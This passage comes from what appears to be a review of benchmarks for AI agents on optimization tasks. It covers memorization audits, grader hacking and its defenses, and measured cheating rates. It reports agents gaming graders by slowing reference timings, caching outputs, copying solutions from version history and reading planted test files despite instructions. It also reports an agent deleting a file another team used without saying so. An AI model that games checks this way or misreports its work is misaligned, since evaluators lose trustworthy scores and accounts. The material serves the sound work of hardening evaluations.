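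To estimate what the models had memorized, Pellegrino and Mauro gave them the first half of each description and asked for the rest. They judged that Claude 4 came close to the original on five of the eleven descriptions, GPT-4 on four and DeepSeek-R1 on six. They then moved each problem to a new setting while trying to keep its structure, and finally added a distracting sentence.

| Correct formulations, of 11 | Claude 4 | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
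|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| New setting | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| New setting and distraction | 2 | 3 | 5 |

One problem is to schedule a car factory that has to build a given number of cars of each type. All three models formulated it correctly and could also complete the problem's text. When the factory made knapsacks with accessories instead, all three used a single total for the knapsacks rather than a separate demand for each type. Pellegrino and Mauro suspect that the models had relied on memory of the car version.

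The fall in the last row is weaker evidence of memorization. In one distraction, the company wanted to "maximise the amount of items each knapsack can contain", so the models maximized it. The researchers counted this as an error because the original problem has nothing to maximize, but a human consultant might well have done the same. Pellegrino and Mauro acknowledge that some of their new texts may be ambiguous or harder than the originals.

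A new story also doesn't always hide the old problem. GPT-4 recognized Sudoku when it was rewritten as a puzzle about queens in different garments. DeepSeek-R1 recognized the Golomb ruler, a classic problem about marks on a ruler, in a story about signal beacons. An engineer would get credit for recognizing a problem this way. A rewording test therefore measures how well a model connects a new description to a familiar problem, and a high score doesn't show that the problem was new to the model.

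### Remembering the source paper

*FrontierOR* removes titles, authors and most telltale terms from its 180 tasks, but a model could still recognize the published work behind them. To audit for this, its developers gave each model only the title of a source paper and asked it to describe the problem and the algorithm. A second AI system, which could read the paper, flagged answers that contained accurate details unlikely to follow from the title alone.

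The audit flagged Claude Fable 5 on 103 of the 180 papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro came next with 30, followed by GPT-5.6-Sol with 29 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 25. If Claude Fable 5 had owed its lead to memory, its scores should have dropped sharply without those 103 tasks. They hardly changed:

| Claude Fable 5's share of large instances | All 180 tasks | Without the 103 flagged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible solution | 0.69 | 0.67 |
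| Within 1% of Gurobi, or better | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| As above, and at least as fast as Gurobi | 0.39 | 0.42 |

Removing tasks also changes the test's difficulty, so a small drop in score could hide a larger effect of memory if the remaining tasks were easier. A second comparison suggests they were not easier. *FrontierOR* recalculated every model's scores on the 74 tasks for which the audit had flagged no model. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-R1, each flagged on only six papers, lost 7 points on the second measure, while Claude Fable 5 lost 3. Memory of six papers can hardly explain a 7-point loss, so the 74 tasks were probably somewhat harder than average for these models.

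The audit can err in both directions. A model might recall nothing from a title but recognize the problem from its description, or it might describe an algorithm correctly and never think of it during the test. Still, the result fits the task. Even if a paper on routing explains a method in a few pages, the model has to turn it into a fast, correct program for another input format. No model found a feasible solution on more than 80% of the instances, even on the tasks where the audit had flagged it.

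### Answers in public libraries

An agent with internet access can look up online answers it hasn't memorized. Sun and colleagues hide the test instances of *CO-Bench* while the agent develops its program, but this achieves little if the agent can download most of the problems from OR-Library.

An agent could also get around the ten-second time limit by storing published solutions in the program and returning one whenever the input matched. A published objective value alone wouldn't be enough, since the checker needs the actual decisions, but the agent could use it to estimate how much room for improvement was left.

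Some of the scheduling problems in *CO-Bench* come from Taillard's article, so an agent could even rebuild instances from their published seeds. A designer can avoid this by running Taillard's procedure with new seeds. The new instances have no published solutions to copy, but they also lack the results of decades of research, so a designer who wants an equally strong reference has to run solvers for a long time.

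Srivastava and colleagues found that web search improved GPT-5's scores by 16 to 17 points on three fixed sets of mathematics questions, but by only about 1.5 points on the hard puzzles in *BeyondBench*. This is good evidence that the answers to new instances are not online. The comparison doesn't separate looking up answers from looking up methods, so the gain on the fixed sets could have come partly from methods.

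*FrontierOR* disables the network while the submitted programs run. But its instances are fixed and its code and data are public, so the training data of later models may include them. Reading answers from the test environment is a separate problem that belongs with attacks on the grader.

### Does practice on one puzzle help with others?

Reinforcement learning needs only a generator and a checker, so anyone who publishes a generated benchmark also provides the means to train on it. Developers have built large collections of generators and checkers for such training. A high score after practice on one family of puzzles is still some evidence of ability on other tasks if the practice improves reasoning in general, but it is much weaker evidence if the gain stays within that family.

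Several studies found that training on some tasks improves results on others. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained models on one category of generated tasks and tested them on others. Training on games improved results by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on a category called cognition, even though the models remained poor at the games themselves. These experiments partly rewarded models for giving the answer in the right format, which the models learned first. Learning the format can improve a model's results on every task without improving its reasoning.

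*NP-Engine* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on NP-hard problems, and the model beat GPT-4o on the project's own benchmark. It also improved at logic, mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, and these gains grew with the variety of training tasks. *Forge* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also reports better general reasoning after training on ten NP-hard problems.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports the most striking transfer, in a model of the same size trained on constraint puzzles and no mathematics. Before the puzzle training, the model solved 16% of a hard set of olympiad mathematics problems at least once in 32 attempts per problem. Afterwards it solved 36%. This measure counts problems the model solves even occasionally, so its accuracy on a single attempt may be far lower.

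Other experiments showed little transfer. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model trained on logic problems scored about 97% on a logic test, while models trained on puzzles, mathematics or science scored roughly 30% or below. On the puzzle test, only training on puzzles helped much, and it raised the score to only about 30%.

Training on too narrow a set of tasks can make a model worse at others. *PuzzleCraft* (2025) trained an image-reading model on jigsaws, missing patches or rotated pictures. Training on one kind of puzzle improved the model on that kind but left it worse on the others than before training. Training on a mixture of all three improved all three. *Gym-V* (2026) found the same pattern across six categories of visual task, where broad training transferred but training on geometry made some other results worse. It found even less transfer between games played over many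 turns. Training on a game about crossing a frozen lake lowered scores on the number puzzle 2048, apparently because the model had learned a default strategy that was wrong for 2048.

The studies most likely disagree because their training tasks differ in variety, although they also differ in models, test tasks and measures. The evidence for transfer is stronger when a model trains on a broad collection of tasks than when it trains on tasks from a single generator. Even with a broad collection, a model's score on a task family it trained on will overstate how well it does on families it did not train on.

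### Contamination or real skill

*NPHardEval* and *BeyondBench* report nearly the same experiment but interpret it in opposite ways. *NPHardEval* treats training on old versions of the benchmark as an attempt to hack it, while *BeyondBench* calls learning strategies from similar problems "genuine algorithmic learning" and says its test is meant to measure this.

There are good reasons not to treat training on a type of task as cheating. An agent that can route vans in new instances of any size has that skill, even if it learned it by training on similar instances. We don't accuse students of cheating because they practiced long division, and it would be odd to penalize a developer for teaching a model something useful.

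Srivastava and colleagues go further and claim that a model can improve on their test only by learning genuine algorithms. New instances don't guarantee this, because a model can also improve by learning the answer format or a regularity of the generator, such as the fully used resources in Ren and colleagues' linear programs. Either would help on instances generated from new seeds, but not on a problem supplied by a real company.

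Much of the dispute comes from using one score for two purposes. A company that wants an agent to plan its deliveries should welcome practice on delivery problems, if its own deliveries resemble the practice problems. Someone who uses the same score to judge general planning ability needs to know how much of that practice each model has had. Without that information, the trained 7-billion-parameter model in *BeyondBench* would seem to reason better than the untrained model twice its size, when the main difference could be 66,000 practice puzzles.

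A tester can separate some of these explanations by changing more than the seed. A second generator for the same problem, written independently and building instances differently, would expose a model that had learned the quirks of the first. Larger instances would expose methods that work only at the size the model practiced on. To find out whether the skill extends to other kinds of problem, the tester has to keep some kinds entirely private, including their rules and generators, and use them sparingly, because a provider that has seen one instance can write a generator for the rest.

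## How agents can cheat the grader, and the defences

Grader hacking, which researchers usually call reward hacking, means getting credit by exploiting the grader instead of solving the task. An exact checker rules out some of the easiest ways to do it. Suppose an agent claims that its 20-block tour is the 16-block optimum and adds a page arguing that no shorter tour exists. A language model acting as judge might accept this, because such judges tend to give unearned credit (Luo, Luu and colleagues, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, 2026). The delivery checker ignores both the argument and the stated length.

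An agent's report is poor evidence even when the agent is not trying to cheat. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave coding agents 69 long programming tasks with 574 steps in total. When an agent reported that a step was complete and named no shortcoming, the step failed its tests 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps.

A delivery tour cannot score better than its true length allows if the checker applies every rule of the task to the original instance and its result reaches the scoreboard unchanged. But the checker doesn't verify how the agent found the tour. If the agent copies a 16-block tour from a file of reference solutions, the checker still correctly scores it as optimal.

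Catching copying requires looking at how the agent worked. The US standards agency NIST (2025) urges evaluators to search transcripts of agents' runs for cheating. One form it describes is solution contamination, where an agent uses information that the test's designers did not intend it to have and that it would lack in the real setting.

### What can go wrong around the checker

The risk of cheating depends on what the agent submits. The grader only has to read a tour, which is a short list of letters, but it has to run a routing algorithm, sometimes on the same machine as the checker, the reference values and the clock. The submitted program might read files it should not see, change the checker, or leave a process running that alters the score afterwards.

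When a test scores speed, as *FrontierOR* does, an agent may be able to cheat by distorting the timing. KernelBench, which tests how well agents write fast code for graphics chips, divides a reference program's running time by that of the agent's program. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking agent that slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own. The grader recorded the agent's code as 93,862 times faster.

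A loose tolerance can also inflate a score, even if nobody touches the grader's files. Suppose the bakery's original supplies are 8 units of flour and 9 of oven time, and the checker lets a plan exceed each by a small amount t. Adding the flour constraint to twice the oven constraint proved that no plan earns more than 26. With the tolerance, the same sum raises that limit to 26 + t + 2t, or 26 + 3t. A tolerance of 0.000001 is harmless, but a tolerance of 0.1 allows a plan of 2.02 loaves and 3.04 cakes that earns 26.3, although the bakery doesn't have the supplies to make it.

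Forgotten constraints can do far more damage. If the programmer checks that no stop appears twice but forgets to check that every stop appears, the checker accepts the 14-block tour without stop E. It also accepts a van that never leaves the depot, with a length of 0. An agent can submit such a tour without intending to cheat. If it writes a search program guided by the checker's output, the search will move toward invalid tours that the checker accepts.

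Luo and colleagues distinguish an unearned pass, where the answer passes without a real solution, from a violation. They call a pass a violation only when there is evidence of a specific exploit, evidence that the agent knowingly chose it, and a connection between the exploit and the grade.

### Defenses and who uses them

Benchmark developers have specific defenses against most of these weaknesses. One example below is *Frontier-Eng* (2026), a set of 47 engineering tasks, including three groups of job-shop instances and five inventory problems.

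| Weakness | Defense | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misstates its objective value | Recompute the value from the decisions | Tso and colleagues |
| The agent can read the tests or the reference solution | Keep both outside the agent's environment | Li and colleagues |
| The agent can change the checker or write its own score | Lock the checker's files and take the score from its own log | *Frontier-Eng* |
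| A submitted program has stored the answers to known inputs | Generate the inputs at grading time | *Multi-step SWE* |
| A submitted program distorts the timing | Have the grader build the timing code itself | *Multi-step SWE* |
| The checker lacks a rule | Attack the checker before release | *Multi-step SWE*, Zhong and colleagues |

Li and colleagues run each agent in an isolated environment, and a validator that the agent cannot see grades the result. Before a task enters the benchmark, human reviewers look for leaks and shortcuts and check that the hidden rules match the published ones. This last check keeps honest agents from failing for breaking an unpublished rule.

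*Frontier-Eng* has three layers of protection. First, the evaluator's files are read-only, and each submission runs in a temporary folder containing only the files that the agent may use. Second, the benchmark takes the score from the evaluator's output and ignores any score that the submission writes. Third, where the task allows it, the benchmark uses several seeds, random inputs or multiple scenarios to make shortcuts less reliable. An agent can still read a read-only file. This is harmless for the physics simulator in one of the battery-charging tasks, but a reference tour must be kept where the agent can't read it.

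In 18 of its tasks, *Multi-step SWE* asks agents to make existing software faster. The grader generates inputs when it runs, and uses different ones to test correctness and speed. During development, the researchers attacked their own graders and found that a program could store its outputs and return them when an input was repeated. This made one encryption function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The grader now changes the input on every timed call.

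Testers can easily copy this defense for routing and scheduling algorithms by using a generator and drawing a new seed after the agent submits its program. The solver can't start computing the reference values until the new instances exist, so those values arrive later. Planted instances avoid this delay because they are built around a known solution.

### A score that beats a proved bound

Solvers also make it possible to check the grader's results against a proven limit. Suppose the grader reports that an agent has found a valid 14-block tour. The earlier proof shows that no tour of the map is shorter than 16 blocks, so there must be an error, and it could be in any of three places.

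The grader may have failed to check a rule and accepted a tour such as D-A-B-C-D, which leaves out stop E. The instance may have changed. If a copying error put E at (2,0) instead of (2,1), the tour D-A-B-C-E-D would be 14 blocks long. Or the solver may have computed its bound for a different problem. If the written task lets the van finish at its last stop, D-A-E-B-C is a valid answer of 14 blocks, and the solver was wrong to assume that the van returns to D.

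The alarm therefore doesn't prove that the agent cheated, and in the last case the agent did nothing wrong. A person has to read the submitted tour, recompute its length from the original file and compare the formulation with the task description. The same check works on published results, some of which have included schedules shorter than a proved lower bound.

If the agent merely claims that its tour is 14 blocks long and the checker calculates 20, the claim is false but the grader is working. The bound shows that the claim is false even if the agent never submits the tour.

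An alarm based on a bound misses any cheating that produces a possible score. An agent that copies the reference tour scores 16, the same as an agent that finds it honestly. Weak bounds miss more cheating. In the earlier example with an incumbent of 100 and a bound of 75.7, a faked score of 80 would look like a discovery.

Some scoring formulas also hide impossible results. Li and colleagues limit their quality score to 1, so a result beyond the bound gets the same score as one that reaches it. Tso and colleagues calculate quality from the absolute size of the gap. With a bound of 16 blocks, an impossible tour of 14 and an honest one of 18 are both 12.5% away, so both would score 87.5%. A grader can catch impossible results by comparing the raw objective with the bound before converting it into a score.

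The comparison needs a small allowance for rounding, such as the 0.1% that Tso and colleagues use. For the bakery, the allowance follows from the proof, which shows that the checker's tolerance can account for a profit of up to 26 + 3t but no higher.

### A task with no solution

Suppose the agent has to find a tour of at most 15 blocks on the same map. The proof that every tour takes at least 16 also shows that this task is infeasible, so any report of success is false. If the grader awards a pass, that should trigger the same alarm as a score of 14.

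As with the river-crossing puzzles, the designer has to know that the task is impossible. With a solver, the designer can easily produce many such tasks by solving generated instances and setting each limit just below the optimum. A limit of 15 is a better test than 13, because driving to B and back already takes 14 blocks, so an agent could see at a glance that 13 is impossible.

The answer format has to let the agent reply that no such tour exists or that it found none. Otherwise an agent without a tour can't answer honestly and still follow the instructions. Some tasks should also set the limit at 16, so that an agent can't get a perfect score by calling every task impossible. The reply "none exists" is false on those tasks, though "I found none" may be an honest report of failure.

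An agent that submits the route D-A-B-C-E-D and reports its length as 15 blocks, when it is actually 16, may simply have added the distances incorrectly. The evidence of deception is much stronger if the transcript shows that the agent's own program calculated 16 before the agent reported 15.

The closest evidence comes from coding. ImpossibleBench gives models programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so a program can pass only by exploiting the tests. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested four models on ImpossibleBench, and the models cheated on 78% to 100% of its tasks. The same models cheated on at most 2% of the tasks in EvilGenie, another test of cheating in programming.

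The high rates may not carry over to delivery tours. A coding agent given contradictory instructions may decide that the tests matter more than the specification. The request for a 15-block tour contains no such conflict, and a false claim of success would not pass a working checker. Infeasible tours would therefore mainly test whether the agent reports its failure honestly.

### How many graders can agents fool?

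Zhong and colleagues instructed three leading models to pass tasks without solving them. The 1,968 tasks came from five benchmarks of terminal work, in which an agent types commands into a computer. The models couldn't see the graders' code but still found ways to cheat on 323 tasks, or 16%. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026), by an overlapping team, reported cheating on 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. Both papers report 3,632 cheating runs, so part of the difference may come from how the teams grouped the tasks. The researchers told the models to cheat, so both percentages show how many tasks the models could cheat on, not how often agents cheat unprompted.

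Zhong and colleagues also used three agents to repair graders automatically. A "hacker" looks for a way to pass without solving the task, and a "fixer" changes the grader to block it. A "solver" then attempts the task honestly, to check that the new grader still accepts real solutions. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

A stronger model tested the repaired graders by trying exploits from published reports. Its success rate fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench. The KernelBench tasks share one grader, so a repair found on one task protects all of them, whereas each Terminal Bench task has its own tests. Like KernelBench, a generated routing benchmark uses one checker for every instance.

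Automatic repairs can block legitimate solutions. To save computing time on KernelBench, the researchers checked each repair against a reference solution instead of running a solver agent. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of compiling code, and nobody noticed at first because the reference solution did not use it.

The October study first moves grading to a separate environment, copying over only the agent's expected output, and then runs the repair cycle. The table shows how often attacks by Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench.

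| What the attacker knew | Original grader | After separation | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

The model's success rate on honest attempts fell only slightly, from 93.1% to 91.2%. Separation stopped most attacks based on published exploits but did almost nothing against an attacker that could read the grader's code.

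Tour checkers should be harder to cheat than many terminal graders. Those graders check for signs that the agent did the work, such as a command that lists the right screen resolutions, and an agent can sometimes produce the signs without doing the work. A complete tour checker applies the definition of a valid tour. Reading its code doesn't help an agent cheat, because the only way to get a length of 16 is to submit a valid 16-block tour. This argument applies much less to agents that submit programs than to those that submit decisions. It is also an inference, since the experiments covered coding and terminal tasks, not tours.

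### How often do agents cheat unprompted?

Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 runs that had passed tests of coding and other agent work. Cheating rates changed most on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real software projects. They confirmed that Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 24% of 49 tasks and Claude Fable 5 on 73% of the same tasks. The confirmed rate for the later Claude Fable 5.1 was 11% of 36 tasks. Among OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 68% for GPT-5.6-Sol to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The most common exploit was finding the official solution in the project's version history.

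Settings such as network access differed between runs, so these comparisons are not controlled experiments. A model that stops cheating may also fail the task, and failed tasks are left out of its figures. This exclusion explains only a small part of the improvement in Anthropic's models. Claude Fable 5 had cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that Claude Fable 5.1 passed.

Another method is to plant an opportunity to cheat and record whether the agent takes it. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni put the solution and tests for each of 89 terminal tasks in a folder the agent could open. A note in the folder indicated that the agent should not explore it, and sensors recorded every access to the planted files.

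With no warning in the prompt, GPT-5.6-Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs. A general instruction to avoid vulnerabilities reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to access solutions or tests reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 47.7% of runs with no warning, in 59.8% with the general warning, and still in 16.3% when the prompt told it not to read that folder. The general warning is the most realistic case, because a designer who knew about a leak would close it.

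Counting every access as cheating is a little harsh. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The sensors also miss any cheating that doesn't involve the planted files.

Most of these figures come from coding and terminal work. The figures closest to combinatorial optimization come from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), which planted two ways to cheat in text games, a hidden solution file and a bug in the game's code. The games include the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-Puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. In tests of five models, most cheated more often when there were more disks or the board was more thoroughly shuffled. Across all 21 games, twelve models cheated in 17.2% of trials on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1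 Fast.

If routing tasks follow the same pattern, agents will be most likely to cheat on the largest instances, where the solver's bound is often weakest and an impossible score is hardest to recognize. A tester could check this by leaving a reference tour alongside instances of increasing size and recording how often agents copy it.

The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models in 25 scenarios and gives the average share of runs in which each agent cheated. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). Models from the same developer can differ widely, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти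 OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), also gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4%. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could therefore come from a single scenario, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% could not. Gray Swan describes the scenarios as ordinary tasks and defines cheating more broadly than grader hacking. In one example Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A rate from the tracker therefore does not estimate how often the model would cheat on a scheduling benchmark.

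Cheating can also spread between agents that see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, and told some of the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when there were no earlier submissions to look at, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

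This matters for optimization because many agents improve a program over several rounds while looking at earlier attempts. *Frontier-Eng* lets the agent see the full history of attempts and scores. If Vaid's result holds there, the tester would have to delete an exploit from the history before the next round, as well as give it a score of zero.

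## How well current agents do, and what tool access changes

Published scores on solver-verified tasks range from below 1% to above 98%, partly because testers allow different tools. Without tools, a model has to search for a solution itself, while with a solver it mainly has to describe the problem correctly. Benchmarks that allow a solver usually have harder tasks, so comparing scores between two benchmarks doesn't isolate the solver's effect.

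The scores also go out of date quickly. The newest model in the results below is Qwen3.8-Max, which came out in August 2026, so the results don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Neon.

### Answers without code

In February 2026, Tso and colleagues gave six models one attempt each at the 200 tasks in *ConstraintBench*.

| Model | Feasible | Feasible and within 0.1% of the optimum |
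|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5% | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | 50.5% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.5% | 8.5% |

The totals don't show the large differences between kinds of problem. Averaged over the six models, feasibility was 85.0% for choosing depot locations, 41.7% for vehicle routing and 0.8% for assigning crews. The models' ranking also changes with the kind of problem. On vehicle routing, o4-mini found feasible plans for 75% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 for only 10%.

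Some of the lowest scores may reflect unclear instructions. In project planning, where average feasibility was 8.3%, nearly all the models gave tasks too few periods on nearly every problem. Tso and colleagues conclude that the models misunderstand how durations work. But a model would also make this error every time if it counted the finishing period differently from the checker. In bin packing, the models often used bins that did not exist, such as "b2-1", which looks like a name for the first copy of bin b2. GPT-5.2-pro still solved 70% of the packing tasks, so it was possible to follow the prompt. Without project planning and crew assignment, its overall feasibility would be 81%.

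*Reasoning in a Combinatorial and Constrained World* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also bans code and solvers, but varies problem size. Its benchmark, NLCO, has 43 kinds of problem in three sizes, with 50 instances of each kind at each size. Each cell below gives the percentage of feasible answers, then the percentage that also matched the reference value.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
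|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.8 / 91.6 | 97.5 / 76.8 | 95.4 / 60.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9 / 90.9 | 98.0 / 72.8 | 95.5 / 57.2 |
| o4-mini | 98.9 / 89.3 | 96.5 / 70.7 | 92.5 / 53.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, without extended reasoning | 70.4 / 38.7 | 58.1 / 17.5 | 48.9 / 7.8 |

On larger instances, the strongest models still satisfied the constraints but found the optimal answer less often, and more thinking did not make up for this. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 63% more text on large instances than on small ones, yet its share of optimal answers fell by 31 points. Problems whose objective was a worst case, such as minimizing the longest of several routes, were especially hard. GPT-5.1 matched the reference on 56% of them, compared with 77% of problems whose objective was a simple sum.

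The two benchmarks seem to give conflicting results about what is difficult for models. Tso and colleagues call feasibility the main bottleneck in *ConstraintBench*, but it is nearly solved in NLCO. The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, since o4-mini scored 50.5% on *ConstraintBench* and 92.5% on the largest NLCO instances. A more likely reason is that NLCO puts textbook problems into everyday stories, while *ConstraintBench* adds special rules, such as one depot that may open only if another does. A model may have learned to solve knapsack problems in training, but it has to get each special rule from the prompt.

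### The same problems with a solver

Jiang and colleagues then asked the same models to write programs that call Gurobi, and tested the programs on the large instances. This is the most direct measurement of what a solver adds.

| Model | Optimal answers, no code | Optimal answers, Gurobi program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.9% | 83.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 57.2% | 76.9% |
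| o4-mini | 53.1% | 56.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.9% | 53.1% |

Llama 4 Maverick solved almost no large instances by reasoning alone, but with Gurobi it matched o4-mini's score without tools. o4-mini itself barely improved with Gurobi. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini tied without code but were 24 points apart with it, so the ranking of models without tools is a poor predictor of their ranking with tools.

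With the solver, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote fewer tokens per problem, about 5,800 instead of 20,600. Tso and colleagues advise against using direct answers in real operations, where they expect formulating the problem and running a solver to be more reliable.

With Gurobi available, even the best model failed on 16% of the instances, probably mostly because its program described the wrong problem or contained a coding error.

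### From business files to a plan

Most of the work in *ORAgentBench*, published in June 2026, is describing the problem. The agent has 45 minutes to turn business files into a program that uses the SCIP solver, and the program then has five minutes to produce a plan. Li and colleagues tested 14 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools.

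The best combination, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 38 of 107 tasks, or 35.51%. It passed seven of the 34 hard tasks, or 20.59%. It found feasible plans for 57% of all tasks, which means many of its plans obeyed every rule but were not good enough to pass.

Li and colleagues attribute 54.8% of all failures to modelling errors, such as a rule that the agent left out or encoded wrongly. In one of the easy tasks, a small factory had to fill at least a minimum share of each of 20 orders. GPT-5.4 let its program reject orders altogether, and the resulting plan dropped three. Being able to run code and test the result didn't help, because the checker the agent wrote contained the same misreading of the task and approved the plan.

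*VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a harness of the same name meant to fix this. The harness checks each plan with programs written from the task's rules. A second agent, which hasn't seen the first agent's reasoning, reads the task and looks for violations the programs don't cover. The harness keeps a revision only if the checks find no new violations.

With GPT-5.4 as the model, VERAS passed 46 of the 107 tasks, compared with the 38 that Li and colleagues reported for Codex. On hard tasks, VERAS passed 12 and Codex passed seven. The gain would probably be smaller elsewhere, because Ma and colleagues looked at failures on these same tasks while developing VERAS, did not rerun Codex, and did not match the amount of computing the two systems used.

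The baseline of 38 tasks is also rather low. Li and colleagues gave every agent in their main test four short guides to optimization methods, but GPT-5.4 in Codex passed 42 tasks without them. Compared with that run, VERAS passes four more tasks rather than eight, though it still passes twice as many hard tasks (12 versus six).

Ma and colleagues also switched off parts of VERAS on six hard tasks. The full system had passed five of them, and without the second agent it passed none. This comparison may overstate the second agent's contribution, because the full system's result came from the original run, while the reduced versions were run later. The original run had passed only 35% of all hard tasks, so some of those five passes may have been lucky, and the full system might also have done worse on a second run.

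### Programs that must work on new instances

Tests of algorithm design help the agent in another way, by giving it feedback on its attempts. In 2025, Sun and colleagues found that the best single attempt by any model scored 0.65 on *CO-Bench*, where 1 means matching the best known solutions. An o3-mini agent that revised its program over 64 rounds scored 0.842. Conventional solvers scored 0.797 after the researchers spent about 30 minutes per problem choosing and tuning them.

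The agent was less dependable than its average suggests. At most 55.5% of any agent's programs gave valid answers on every test instance of their problem, compared with 61.1% for the conventional solvers. The ten-second limit per instance is partly why both figures are low.

*FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with eight kinds of problem, up to an hour per instance, and routing instances with as many as 10 million cities. It compares agents with the strongest specialized solver for each problem. The agents sometimes beat that solver, but their results varied widely, and the specialized solvers did better overall.

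The similarly named *FrontierOR* has the most recent results. For each task, a model writes one program, which may call Gurobi, and gets up to five chances to fix crashes. Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the main measure, with 39%. This measure requires a program to come within 1% of Gurobi's result and be at least as fast. Nearly all of Claude Fable 5's programs ran without crashing, but they often failed to find a feasible solution to a large instance. Across the twelve models, the most common faults were missing or wrong constraints and output in the wrong format.

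On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 51%. *FrontierOR* then tested three systems that start from the model's programs and revise them, with 20 candidates per task. After each candidate, the system receives feedback on which constraints the solution broke and how the candidate's objective value and running time compare with Gurobi's. The best system, CORAL, raised the score to 78%, and the other two reached 76%.

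GPT-5.6-Sol made all of these revisions, although its single attempts had scored only 9% on the same tasks. Starting from a good program and getting reliable feedback evidently helped it a great deal. A company could run Gurobi to get a reference, but it would also need a correct checker for its problem, and the factory example shows that an agent may fail to write one.

Revision also overfitted the programs to the instance used for feedback. CORAL succeeded on 98% of those instances but on only 78% of the four held-out instances per task. Held-out results improved on 22 tasks and got worse on seven.

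### Should the model write its own search?

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (May 2026) compares programs that call a solver with programs that do their own search. For each of 100 kinds of problem, three models each wrote a search in plain Python and two formulations for the solver CP-SAT, one in Python and one in MiniZinc, a specialized modelling language. Each cell gives the percentage of instances solved correctly, with the percentage of returned answers that were correct in brackets.

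| Method | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own search in Python | 63.4 (81.2) | 60.6 (85.6) | 29.1 (60.9) |
| CP-SAT through Python | 70.2 (89.3) | 71.6 (87.8) | 43.9 (83.9) |
| CP-SAT through MiniZinc | 52.2 (92.4) | 54.4 (92.5) | 30.0 (88.8) |

All three AI models did best when they used the solver through Python. They solved far fewer instances with the same solver through MiniZinc, probably because they were trained on less MiniZinc code. But the answers they did return through MiniZinc were the most reliable, since MiniZinc rejects many faulty constraint models before the search starts.

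The study also examined 750 wrong answers from the Python solver programs. In every case, the model mistranslated the text. Often it dropped one or two constraints from a long description, or arranged the output differently from what the checker required. Sometimes it wrongly matched the task to a well-known problem too early, for example treating a shopping trip across several markets as a tour that must visit every market.

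When the prompt also asked for efficient code, the typical speed-up was at most 12%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's score with CP-SAT through Python fell from 43.9% to 36.5%. One cause was that the model added limits to narrow the search without proving they were valid. In the whole-number bakery problem, where the best plan earns 22, a model might add the rule "profit is at most 20". The solver would then return 1 loaf and 3 cakes, worth 19, which is optimal only under the added rule.

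*FrontierOR* suggests the opposite. The stronger models it tested more often wrote their own search or combined one with a solver, while the weakest relied heavily on calling Gurobi directly. Differences in scoring explain at least part of the disagreement. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* accepts only optimal answers to optimization problems, so a quick search that ends 0.5% above the optimum fails. *FrontierOR* accepts such an answer, and its instances are so large that Gurobi often can't finish. Leaving the search to a solver is therefore good advice for problems the solver can finish, but less so for very large ones.

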